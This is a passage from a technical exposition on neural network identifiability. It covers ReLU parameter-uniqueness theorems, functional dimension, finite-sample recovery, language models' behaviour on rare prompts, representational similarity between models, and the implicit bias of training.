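The outer neuron switches on along a path that runs up the line $x_1=1$ to $(1,0)$, diagonally to $(0,1)$, and then left along $x_2=1$. Both turns lie on first-layer lines, $x_2=0$ and $x_1=0$. If the outer neuron gave $\operatorname{relu}(x_2)$ a weight of 2, the diagonal would end at $(0,\tfrac12)$ instead. We can therefore tell from the turns which neuron belongs to the later layer and what the relative weights between the layers are.

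Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, used this geometry to design an algorithm that evaluates the network along random lines, locates the points where the slope changes, and fits a flat boundary through nearby ones. The algorithm then tests distant points to check whether the boundary stays straight. If it does, it belongs to a neuron in the first layer, and its equation gives that neuron's incoming weights and bias up to scale and sign. The algorithm determines the sign when it analyzes the next layer. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

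The method requires the function to bend wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the example above does not meet this requirement. The output is zero where the outer neuron is off, so the function bends along the line $x_1=0$ only where $x_2>1$. The method also requires the boundaries of connected neurons to cross, because the weight between two neurons can be determined only where one boundary turns at the other.

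### Theorems for deep ReLU networks

Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved a uniqueness theorem for architectures whose layers never widen. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) later studied networks whose hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2021), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, gave geometric conditions under which two networks that agree on a region must have equivalent parameters. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved the broadest result, in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*.

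All of these theorems determine parameters only up to scaling and reordering, but they differ in which alternatives they exclude. Some compare a parameter setting only with others that satisfy the same geometric conditions. Others compare it with all generic settings, meaning all except a negligible set of special cases. The strongest theorems compare it with every other setting, including those special cases.

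| Theorem | Architectures | Parameters are unique among |
|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Any depth | Settings whose bends are visible and cross as required |
| Phuong and Lampert | Layers never widen, widths at least 2 | Generic settings |
| Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick | Hidden layers at least as wide as the input, which has at least 2 coordinates | Settings whose bends are visible and cross as required |
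| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues (2021) | Layers never widen | Settings that meet the theorem's geometric conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | Input and hidden widths at least 2 | All settings |

Grillo and Montúfar prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with input and hidden widths of at least two has a non-empty open set of identifiable parameters. An open set contains, along with each parameter setting in it, all settings close enough to that one.

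The proof constructs a suitable network layer by layer. The first layer's boundaries cut through a chosen region as nearly parallel sheets. The next layer's boundaries cross every one of these sheets, and the construction repeats inside a smaller region for each further layer. At every input in the original region, at least one neuron in each layer is active, because a layer with no active neurons would make the output constant and hide the earlier bends. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick had used a similar construction, but according to Grillo and Montúfar it does not appear to guarantee that the crossings stay visible in the output.

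Small parameter changes preserve all these properties, so the construction yields an open set of parameter settings. The pattern of bends is a property of the function, so any other generic setting that realises the same function must have matching neurons in matching layers. A non-generic setting could still realise the same function without this match, but non-generic settings realise only a lower-dimensional family of functions, and removing that family leaves an open set of identifiable settings.

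The word "most" in the title refers to architectures, not parameter settings. An open set has positive volume, but that volume may be small, so the theorem doesn't imply that a typical network is identifiable, whether trained or randomly initialized. Grillo and Montúfar list the set's volume and distribution among the open questions. They also conjecture that some architectures with an input or hidden layer of width one have no identifiable parameters.

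They also prove that removing every unnecessary neuron does not guarantee identifiability. Suppose that two neurons in the last hidden layer receive non-negative inputs $h_1,h_2$ and compute

$$p=\operatorname{relu}(2h_1+h_2+1),\qquad q=\operatorname{relu}(h_1+2h_2+1).$$

Suppose two hidden neurons compute $p$ and $q$, and both are always active, so the ReLU never affects them. For any positive $t$, the first neuron can compute $p+tq$ instead, and the output layer can recover $p$ by subtracting $tq$. The function stays the same, although the change is neither a scaling nor a reordering of the neurons. If the network has two outputs that use $p$ and $q$ differently, it may need both neurons.

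The theorem covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, all widths at least two, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Each has an open set of parameter settings in which no neuron is removable but a continuous redundancy remains. The smallest example has layer widths 2, 2, 4 and 2. After accounting for scaling, 22 of its 28 parameter directions can change the function, and mixing two always-active neurons reduces this to 20. Networks with one fewer neuron have at most 18 such directions, so they cannot realise all the functions in this 20-dimensional family. The same architecture also has an open set of identifiable settings, so the architecture alone does not show whether a particular network has hidden redundancy.

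*Flat oceans* (2026) lists complete descriptions of equivalent parameter settings for tanh-type networks, ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and generic three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck. Deep ReLU networks in general still lack such a description. For transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Grillo and Montúfar say the classification of symmetries is just beginning.

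### Functional dimension

Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022), in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks*, define the functional dimension at a parameter setting as the number of independent ways in which tiny parameter changes can alter the function. Subtracting it from the number of parameters gives the redundancy at that setting. The functional dimension of an architecture is the largest value that any setting attains:

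$$\max_{w,X}\ \operatorname{rank}\frac{\partial f_w(X)}{\partial w},$$

where $X$ is a finite list of inputs. Each row of the matrix shows how one output responds to small changes in the parameters, and the rank counts the independent responses.

Grillo and Montúfar show that if the input and hidden widths are at least two, this number equals the parameter count minus the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron contributes one direction in which rescaling its weights changes the parameters but not the function, and at the best settings there are no other such directions.

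A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has six incoming weights, three hidden biases, three outgoing weights and one output bias, or 13 parameters in all. Its functional dimension is $13-3=10$. The same number follows directly from the formula for a neuron. If $v$ is positive,

$$v\operatorname{relu}(u_1x_1+u_2x_2+b)=\operatorname{relu}(vu_1x_1+vu_2x_2+vb).$$

The neuron has four parameters, but its contribution depends on only three products. The same is true when $v$ is negative, except that the contribution has a minus sign in front. Three neurons therefore give nine independent numbers, and the output bias is the tenth.

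Each observed output gives one equation. At almost every parameter setting with functional dimension 10, nine observations leave at least one direction in which the function changes while all nine outputs stay fixed. Fewer than ten scalar observations therefore cannot determine the function, even among functions very close to it. Even ten may not be enough, because if one neuron is inactive at all ten inputs, small changes to its weights leave every observed output unchanged.

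Symmetries account for very few of the ways a large network's parameters can change without changing its training outputs. The image network from the earlier count has 1,209,866 parameters and 512 hidden neurons. If the neurons are ReLUs, scaling accounts for 512 parameter directions, which leaves a functional dimension of 1,209,354. The training images supply 500,000 output values, so at a setting with full functional dimension, at least 709,354 independent directions change the function without changing any training output, to first order.

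This calculation uses the maximum functional dimension. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues show that functional dimension varies across parameter settings, so a trained network may have a lower value.

### How people cite these theorems

A uniqueness theorem limits which parameters could have produced a given function. It doesn't establish whether data determine that function. In the quadratic example, the values $f(0)$, $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ determine all three coefficients, so the parameters are identifiable exactly, not just up to a symmetry. But the two data points don't determine $f(2)$.

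Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) point out in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that, apart from Stock and Gribonval's work, earlier positive results for deep ReLU networks assume the function is known on the whole input space, or at least on an open region. Vlačić and Bölcskei note a similar assumption in their own theorem, and add that the ambiguity can only grow if the networks have to agree only on a training sample. Such a theorem is not evidence that training data determine a network's predictions, because it assumes the function is already known beyond those data.

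Short summaries also tend to omit conditions on architectures and settings. Rolnick and Körding credit Phuong and Lampert with showing that every architecture includes networks that have only the standard symmetries. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* describes the result as covering only architectures whose layers do not widen with depth.

Chatterjee and Sudijono cite the same work for the claim that in some ReLU architectures permutation and scaling are the only weight transformations that preserve the function. This is right for transformations that work at every parameter setting, because a single identifiable network is enough to rule out any other transformation. But some individual networks allow other changes. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, for example, its incoming weights can change arbitrarily without affecting the function.

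The measure-zero exception in Rolnick and Körding's theorem applies only to networks that already satisfy their assumptions about visible and crossing bends. Rolnick and Körding also report a set of networks of positive measure with additional symmetries, and Grillo and Montúfar's always-active neurons show that such sets exist even among networks without removable neurons. Stock and Gribonval, however, describe Rolnick and Körding as treating the networks that violate their assumptions as a set of measure zero, which would make them negligible.

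### Recovering parameters from a finite sample

Some results do start from finitely many outputs. For a network with one hidden layer, no twins and no disconnected neurons, Stock and Gribonval prove that some finite set of inputs determines the parameters locally, up to scaling. "Locally" means that no other nearby setting gives the same outputs. If the network has $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden neurons, at most

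$$(d+1)(h+1)$$

points are enough. For the network with two inputs and three hidden neurons this is 12, close to the minimum of ten. The catch is that the right points depend on the network. Someone who doesn't yet know where the neurons switch on cannot be sure of placing points on both sides of every bend.

Whether observations determine a network's function can depend on where the inputs lie. Suppose the outputs come from $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ and the model is a single neuron, $f(x)=v\operatorname{relu}(ux+b)$. Observing $f(1)=1$ and $f(2)=2$ determines the function, because the neuron must be active at both inputs and only one line passes through the two points. If the observations are instead $f(-1)=0$ and $f(1)=1$, both $\operatorname{relu}(x)$ and $2\operatorname{relu}(x-0.5)$ fit them, but at $x=2$ the first predicts 2 and the second predicts 3.

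Bona-Pellissier and colleagues developed conditions for local identifiability that apply to any sample and to networks of any depth. They multiply the weights along each path to an output, whether the path starts at an input or a bias. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network's outputs on the sample are linear in these products. Matching those outputs therefore restricts the products to a flat set, and the architecture also restricts them to a curved surface. The parameters are locally identifiable, up to scaling, exactly when the current products are the only point nearby where the two sets meet.

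This criterion is hard to check directly, so Bona-Pellissier and colleagues derive a necessary condition and a slightly stronger sufficient one. Checking either requires only computing the ranks of some matrices and running backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's derivatives.

A global version would have direct consequences for uncertainty. Suppose a network of the same architecture generated the training outputs, and these outputs determine its parameters everywhere, not just locally. Then the training loss has a single global minimum, apart from symmetries. As Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note, the results of training runs that reach this minimum will typically not depend on the optimiser or its random choices. They suggest that a user might accept a somewhat smaller and less accurate network in return for this consistency.

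Overparameterised networks cannot meet the requirement. At a typical parameter setting with full functional dimension, the image network above would need at least 120,936 images with ten numerical outputs each, more than twice the 50,000 available. Even that many would only make local recovery possible. Real labels are a further problem because they contain noise and may come from a process that no network of the chosen architecture can reproduce.

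Someone trying to copy a deployed model is in a better position to identify the parameters than someone training a model. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm chooses each query based on earlier answers, and those answers come from the network itself, two advantages that a training set doesn't normally offer.

Recovery also has to tolerate small errors in the outputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono cite an earlier theorem that two networks can compute nearly the same function even when their weights are far apart under every choice of equivalent parameters. Small output errors can therefore cause large errors in the recovered weights. This may not matter for predictions, since the two functions are close wherever the theorem compares them. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open problem.

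### Whether non-identifiability helps learning

Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that networks can always improve on a constant prediction when the input is informative, and that identifiable smooth models sometimes cannot. The two theorems concern the best possible fit to the whole data distribution, with no limit on the amount of data, so they do not show that non-identifiability is an advantage when data are limited.

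In one example, the input is spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. The outcome is 1 with probability 0.6 if $|x|>\tfrac12$ and with probability 0.4 otherwise. A logistic regression curve rises or falls along its whole length, so any improvement in fit on one side is offset by a worse fit on the other. Its best fit by squared error is the constant 0.5. A network with one S-shaped neuron can come arbitrarily close to a step that predicts about 0.467 below $x=\tfrac12$ and 0.6 above it. This step explains a third of the variance that the input can explain.

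The general proof is similar. If the average outcome depends on the input at all, some flat boundary divides the inputs into two sides with different average outcomes. A network with a linear output layer can approximate a step at that boundary and adjust the step's height and level. The proof requires inputs with a continuous distribution for S-shaped activations, and at least two neurons in the last hidden layer for ReLU. The theorem guarantees some improvement over a constant, but the improvement may be tiny.

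In the example, the network succeeds because its output has an adjustable height $\delta$ and level $\gamma$, which also make it non-identifiable. Non-identifiability alone would not have helped. Replacing the slope $\beta$ in logistic regression with a sum $\beta_1+\beta_2$ makes the parameters non-identifiable, but the model still computes the same curves and its best fit is still 0.5.

Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that a smooth model that always learns something must violate at least one of their conditions. Networks violate the condition of identifiability near a constant function. The negative theorem requires outputs that vary smoothly with the parameters, so it does not apply to ReLU models.

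## What unlimited data still leave undetermined

Suppose there are unlimited data, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true function on this interval is $f(x)=x$. Averaging the outcomes near each input reveals the function there, even if single outcomes are noisy. If the hypothesis set contains only quadratics, the data also determine the function outside the interval, because a quadratic that equals $x$ at three inputs equals $x$ everywhere. The prediction at $x=2$ must then be 2. A ReLU network, however, can represent all the functions $\operatorname{relu}(x)+c\operatorname{relu}(x-1)$, which fitted the two data points earlier. These functions all equal $x$ on the interval, but at $x=2$ they predict $2+c$, which can be any value. Whether unlimited data determine predictions outside the support therefore depends on the hypothesis set.

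### Prompts with probability zero

Language models have a support too. Most of them split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability for each possible next token after the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

Training lowers the average of $-\log q$ over texts from some distribution $p$. The average is lowest when $q$ equals $p$, and its excess over that minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

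$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Each text counts in proportion to its probability $p(x)$. If a prompt never occurs under $p$, then the way a model continues it has no effect on the sum. Two models that differ only after such prompts have the same test loss, however large the test set.

Reizinger and colleagues call this functional non-identifiability, and it disappears if every finite sequence of tokens has a positive probability. Besides this and parameter non-identifiability, they introduce a notion for models that are nearly as good as the best one. A property of $p$, such as the ability to answer a certain kind of question, is *ε-non-identifiable* if some distribution $q$ with $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$ lacks it.

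Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2023) as evidence that parameter non-identifiability matters for fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing its function. Training the larger architecture in the usual way led to a different solution with the same pretraining loss, but the two models' accuracies differed by 10% after fine-tuning. Models with the same loss can still compute different functions, so some of that difference may have come from the functions rather than the parameters.

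### A grammar with two rules

Reizinger and colleagues trained small Transformers on an artificial language to demonstrate functional non-identifiability. Each text, such as aabb, has at most 256 letters and obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match, and no a comes after a b. The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so it has probability zero. A model can still obey the first rule by adding bb.

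The test prompts had eight letters. Only five of the 256 possible strings of that length, from aaaaaaaa to aaaabbbb, can begin a text in the language. Reizinger and colleagues measured how often the models completed the other strings so that the numbers of a's and b's matched. They also trained some models with an extra loss term on ungrammatical prompts, using completions that made the counts unequal in the adversarial version and equal in the helpful version, which they call the oracle.

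| Training | Validation loss | Matching counts, average | Matching counts, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The standard figure is an average over 20 random seeds. Untrained networks never matched the counts.

The three losses are close, with the oracle's slightly lower. This difference hardly weakens the argument, because completions of ungrammatical prompts do not affect the validation loss. A more important limit is that the adversarial and oracle models were trained on ungrammatical prompts. Their scores show that one architecture can follow the counting rule usually or never at almost the same loss, but they do not predict the results of ordinary retraining. Since the loss does not depend on whether the standard models follow the rule on these prompts, their 43.7% score must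 come from the kinds of function that the architecture and training procedure favour.

### Prompts that almost never occur

Real text has no grammar that rules out prompts so cleanly. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) also point out in *All or None* that the usual language models calculate probabilities with an exponential function, which is never zero. These models therefore give every text a positive probability, whereas some sequences never occur in internet text. They can approach the data distribution but not equal it, so in practice it matters what near-equality guarantees.

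Take a prefix $s$ that has probability $d$ under $p$, and let $q$ equal $p$ except in what follows $s$. For texts that do not begin with $s$, the ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is 1 and its logarithm is zero. Any other text consists of $s$ and a completion $c$, with probability $p(s)\,p(c\mid s)$. Both models give $s$ the same probability, so $p(s)$ cancels in the ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(s)\,p(c\mid s)\log\frac{p(c\mid s)}{q(c\mid s)}=d\,D,$$

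where $D$ is the divergence between the two models' completions of $s$.

Let $d=10^{-6}$ and $D=10$ nats. If $p$ always follows $s$ with the same continuation, a divergence of 10 nats means that $q$ gives that continuation a probability of $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000. The models disagree strongly about what follows $s$, yet the total divergence is only $dD=10^{-5}$ nats. In the grammar experiment, the standard deviation of the standard models' validation loss was 0.0011, about a hundred times this divergence.

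Unlimited test data would eventually reveal the difference, which no amount of data could do for a prompt with probability zero. But a test set of 100,000 texts has a 90% chance of containing no text that begins with $s$, in which case the two models get exactly the same score.

Changing only which answer is most probable adds even less divergence. Suppose $p$ assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two possible answers to a prompt, and $q$ swaps them. The divergence after the prompt is then 0.08 nats. Even if one text in 10,000 begins with this prompt, the swap adds $8\times10^{-6}$ nats to the total divergence.

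### In-context learning

Reizinger and colleagues use such a swap to prove that in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is ε-non-identifiable. For instance, after "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American", a model may continue a third name with a nationality.

The proof builds on a theorem by Xie and colleagues (2022) about an idealised pretraining distribution. Each document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. The document's hidden concept, such as nationality, sets the model's transition probabilities. A prompt consists of $n$ examples of one concept, separated by a delimiter token, and a final question. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the most probable next token under the pretraining distribution is the right answer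 once $n$ is large enough. A language model that matched this distribution exactly would therefore learn in context.

Reizinger and colleagues prove that a distribution can closely match the original and still give the wrong answer. For any $\varepsilon$ and any sufficiently large $n$, they construct such a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the original. It differs from the original only after prompts of the form just described, where they move just enough probability from the best answer to the runner-up to make the runner-up slightly more likely. The best answer loses at most about half its probability, so $\log(p/q)$ is never much more than $\log 2$. The KL divergence is therefore at most about $\log 2$ times the total probability of texts with this form.

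That probability shrinks quickly as examples are added, because the delimiter has to appear at regular intervals. If the chance of a delimiter at each required place is at most $c<1$, the probability that all $n$ appear is at most $c^n$. With $c=\tfrac12$ and 20 examples, the bound on the divergence is about $7\times10^{-7}$ nats.

The proof assumes that only special hidden states emit the delimiter, and that the limit $c$ applies to every concept except possibly the one in the prompt. That concept has probability zero in the proof because it is a single point in a continuous range. The altered distribution also depends on $n$, so the proposition does not describe one model that fails at every prompt length. More importantly for practice, the result holds only if such prompts are rare. Web pages contain many lists of questions and answers in a fixed format, and a model that got all of these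 wrong would have a noticeably higher loss. The proposition establishes that low loss alone does not guarantee in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues do not conclude that real models lack this ability, since even fairly small Transformers with imperfect loss have it.

### What equal predictions imply about representations

Another line of research asks whether models that make the same predictions also process their inputs in the same way. Many classifiers and language models first turn an input $x$ into a list of $M$ numbers, $f(x)$, called its representation. Each label or token $y$ has a list $g(y)$ of the same length, and the model's probabilities are

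$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}.$$

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models give the same probabilities, their representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation, $f'(x)=Af(x)$, with the same matrix $A$ for every input $x$.

The proof is short. Dividing the probability of label $a$ by that of label $b$ cancels the denominator, and taking the logarithm leaves $f(x)\cdot(g(a)-g(b))$. Since the two models agree on the probabilities,

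$$f'(x)\cdot\big(g'(a)-g'(b)\big)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(a)-g(b)\big).$$

Using $M$ different pairs of labels gives $M$ linear equations for the $M$ numbers in $f'(x)$. They have a unique solution if the $M$ differences $g'(a)-g'(b)$ are linearly independent. The theorem's diversity condition requires this independence in both models, which takes at least $M+1$ labels. The smallest version of the language model GPT-2 easily has enough, with 768 numbers in its representation and about 50,000 tokens as labels.

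The theorem does not hold when there are too few labels. Suppose a model has two labels, $a$ and $b$, a representation $(u,v)$ of two numbers, and $g(a)-g(b)=(1,0)$. The log-odds of $a$ against $b$ are then $u$, so $v$ can be any function of the input without changing any prediction.

Marconato and colleagues removed the diversity condition and the requirement that the representations have the same length. They proved that two next-token predictors have the same distribution exactly when the parts of their representations that affect the probabilities are equal up to a linear transformation. Other parts, like $v$, can differ in any way.

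It follows that if one model has certain linear properties, every model with the same distribution has them too. For example, in some models, a linear function of a text's representation gives the probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would produce if the text were followed by the question "Is the text written in English?". If such a function exists for one model, and depends only on parts of the representation that affect the model's predictions, then one exists for every model with the same distribution.

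These theorems assume that two models make equal predictions, so they cannot explain why the models would agree, or reduce the uncertainty if they don't. Roeder and colleagues' equation holds only for inputs and labels with positive probability under the data. At any other input, $f'(x)$ need not equal $Af(x)$, and the two models may make different predictions. Marconato and colleagues instead assume agreement on every possible sequence of tokens. They argue that sufficiently flexible models, trained to the optimum, would all reproduce the data distribution and so agree. This argument establishes agreement only on prompts with positive probability, because the data distribution does not specify how to continue any others.

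The theorems do have a consequence when someone keeps a trained representation and fits a linear function $w\cdot f(x)$ to a new outcome. Since $w\cdot f'(x)=(A^\top w)\cdot f(x)$, both representations give the same set of linear functions on the support. Enough new data would therefore lead to the same predictions there if the weights are not penalized. With a penalty and limited data, the predictions may differ, because $A$ can change the size of the weights that a given function needs.

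Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to earlier layers in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*. If a network's outputs are identifiable, its internal representations are the same after every optimal training run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift and a limited error. The error is small if the later layers hardly stretch or compress distances, which is difficult to check in practice. Like the earlier results, the guarantee covers almost all inputs under the data distribution and none outside it. Representations can also agree between runs without matching the real causes of the data. Nelson and colleagues call such a match structural identifiability, and they need a further assumption about how the data arise to guarantee it.

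### When predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never agree exactly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee that their representations are similar up to a linear transformation. They constructed pairs of models with fixed representations $f$ that no linear transformation can match, and then increased the length of the label vectors $g$. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the average correlation between the representations, after the best linear matching, stayed at or below 0.001.

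The arithmetic is similar to that for rare prompts, but here the answers are rare. Suppose one model gives two unlikely labels probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$, and another model gives them the reverse. The divergence between the models is only about $7\times10^{-6}$ nats, but each label's log-probability differs by 6.9, and the models' representations must differ enough to produce these large changes.

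Nielsen and colleagues found a similar pattern in two networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, each with two-dimensional representations. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other, between cars and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the matched correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because the networks' predictions were not close despite their similar average losses. The divergence between them was about 1.1 nats.

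Nielsen and colleagues defined a different distance, based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels, and proved that a small value implies similar representations. The bound is informative only if the distance is below $1/(2M)$, and the CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for that. On simulated data, wider networks had smaller distances and more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues had already found on CIFAR-10 that linear similarity grows with the amount of data and the size of the network.

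*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, uses a simpler measure, the squared difference between the models' logits (the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the exponential). KL divergence bounds this distance only if neither model gives any label a probability below some $\tau>0$. Even then, the bound is useful only if the divergence is roughly $\tau$ or less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 0.00002, and it is usually much lower.

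The difference matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher. On a simulated data set, students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy of 99.9%, but their representations had a correlation of only 0.58 with the teacher's. Students trained on logits had the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.999. On images of birds, the KL-trained students classified well, but a linear readout of their representations identified attributes such as crest colour only slightly more often than chance. The readout worked much better for the logit-trained students, though not as well as for the teacher. So a student may be a good substitute for its teacher when only the most likely answer is needed, but a poor one for other uses. Nielsen and colleagues mention ranking unlikely answers and attributing uncertainty.

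*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that if two language models have nearly the same logits, each token's influence on the output is also nearly the same in both. The proof assumes that this influence changes smoothly with the input and fades with distance in the text. The smoothness assumption is necessary because a narrow bump can change a function's slope sharply while barely changing its values.

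### Whether web-scale text covers enough

Large language models train on trillions of tokens, which might seem to cover every prompt that matters. For typical text there is a good argument for this view. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) concerns tests that try to tell two distributions over texts of $n$ tokens apart by reading a text up to some point and then the next $k$ tokens. The paper contains a proof that the advantage of any such test is at most

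$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

With 1,000 tokens, $k=10$ and a divergence of $10^{-5}$ nats, the advantage is at most 0.00022. This bound still allows total disagreement after a prefix of probability $10^{-6}$. A test that looks for that prefix can succeed only on texts that contain it, which are on average one in a million.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared ten models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. It measured how far apart each model's next-token forecasts were for every pair of contexts, then checked whether different models ranked the pairs in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for forecasts and 0.62 for activations in the middle layers. This fits the theorems in that predictions constrain outputs more tightly than internal representations.

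Models can rank contexts similarly and still give different forecasts. Among models with the same tokens, Picozzi found median distances of 0.30 to 0.71 between two models' forecasts for the same context, calculated from the square roots of the probabilities. With two possible tokens, a distance of 0.30 separates a forecast of 50% from one of 78%, and 0.71 separates 50% from about 99.6%. Web-scale training had not removed these disagreements even on natural text. But they are not direct evidence of non-identifiability, because the models differed in size and none had unlimited data. Better training might bring their forecasts closer together.

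Better training on the same kind of text would help less with rare prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, and a network can often handle a new prompt because it resembles familiar ones. But that success depends on how the network generalises, since the data do not contain the prompt. If a kind of prompt has a probability of $10^{-12}$ per document, a corpus of ten billion documents has about a 1% chance of including an example.

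How much this matters depends on where people use the model. Prompts with a probability of $10^{-6}$ in web text may make up all the traffic of a specialised product. In the earlier example, the average divergence between the two models would then be 10 nats instead of $10^{-5}$. Adding such texts to the test set would expose the disagreement even if they made up only 1% of it, because the expected difference in loss would be 0.1 nats per text, ten thousand times as large as before.

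## Which fitting functions training prefers

Networks trained on the true CIFAR10 labels do far better than chance on test images, so training is not equally likely to produce every function that fits the training data. Researchers disagree about how much of this bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

### The smallest fit in a linear model

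Gradient descent, the basic optimiser, starts from some parameter values and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Its preference is easiest to derive for a model that is linear in its parameters, $f_w(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features. For the quadratic, $\phi(x)=(1,x,x^2)$. With squared error, a step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

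$$\Delta w=-\frac{2\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(w\cdot\phi(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\phi(x_i).$$

Each step is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature lists. If $w$ starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of these lists. Suppose the steps are small enough for the process to converge to an exact fit $\hat w$. Any other exact fit has the form $\hat w+v$ with $v\cdot\phi(x_i)=0$ for every example, because both fits make the same predictions on the training inputs. Since $v$ is perpendicular to every feature list, it is also perpendicular to $\hat w$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

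$$\|\hat w+v\|^2=\|\hat w\|^2+\|v\|^2.$$

So gradient descent from zero returns the exact fit with the smallest norm, although nothing in the loss penalises large parameters.

In the quadratic example, the exact fits satisfy $w_0=0$ and $w_1+w_2=1$. Among these, $w_1^2+w_2^2$ is smallest at $w_1=w_2=\tfrac12$, which gives a prediction of 3 at $x=2$. A penalty on $w_2$ alone would instead select the straight line, which predicts 2. Both functions fit the data exactly, so the prediction at $x=2$ depends on the choice of penalty.

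The prediction also depends on the starting point. Because $x$ and $x^2$ are equal at both training inputs, every step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, so $w_1-w_2$ never changes. Starting from $w_1=0$ and $w_2=3$ gives $-x+2x^2$, which predicts 6. In general, gradient descent on such a model returns the exact fit closest to its start.

The way the model is written also affects the prediction. The formula $w_0+w_1x+3ux^2$ describes the same quadratics, but its smallest exact fit has $w_1=0.1$ and $u=0.3$, and predicts 3.8.

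An implicit bias is a preference of this kind that comes from the training method without any explicit penalty. For networks, *Deep lifts* lists results in which gradient methods favour small norms, wide margins between the classes, or flat minima, where small parameter changes barely raise the loss. Each result concerns particular combinations of optimiser and loss. Vardi's survey, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), reports a widespread belief that implicit bias is a key reason networks generalise, but describes theoretical understanding of generalisation as still limited.

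### Random parameters mostly give simple functions

The architecture may favor some functions over others before training begins. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew the parameters of a small network at random and counted the functions that resulted. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one binary output. There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4\times10^{38}$, possible functions from these inputs to the output, and the network can express almost all of them.

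If every function were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again. The function with rank $r$ in order of frequency had a probability of about

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{r\ln(2^{128})}\approx\frac{1}{89\,r},$$

which is 1.1% for the most common function. Extended to the rarest functions, the formula implies a range of about 39 orders of magnitude, far more than any sample could confirm.

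All the common functions were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could describe their output tables briefly. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a bound from information theory,

$$P(f)\le2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. With $a=1$, each extra bit of description halves the largest probability that a function can have. The bound does not prove that the probabilities are unequal, so the experiments are needed to establish that.

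Spare neurons give a more concrete explanation. Suppose a function needs only five neurons per layer, and the network has 1,000. The other 995 always output zero if they have strongly negative biases and tiny incoming weights from the five. The weights leaving these silent neurons can then take any value without changing the function, and they make up 99.5% of the weights between two hidden layers. A function that needs all 1,000 neurons has no such free weights.

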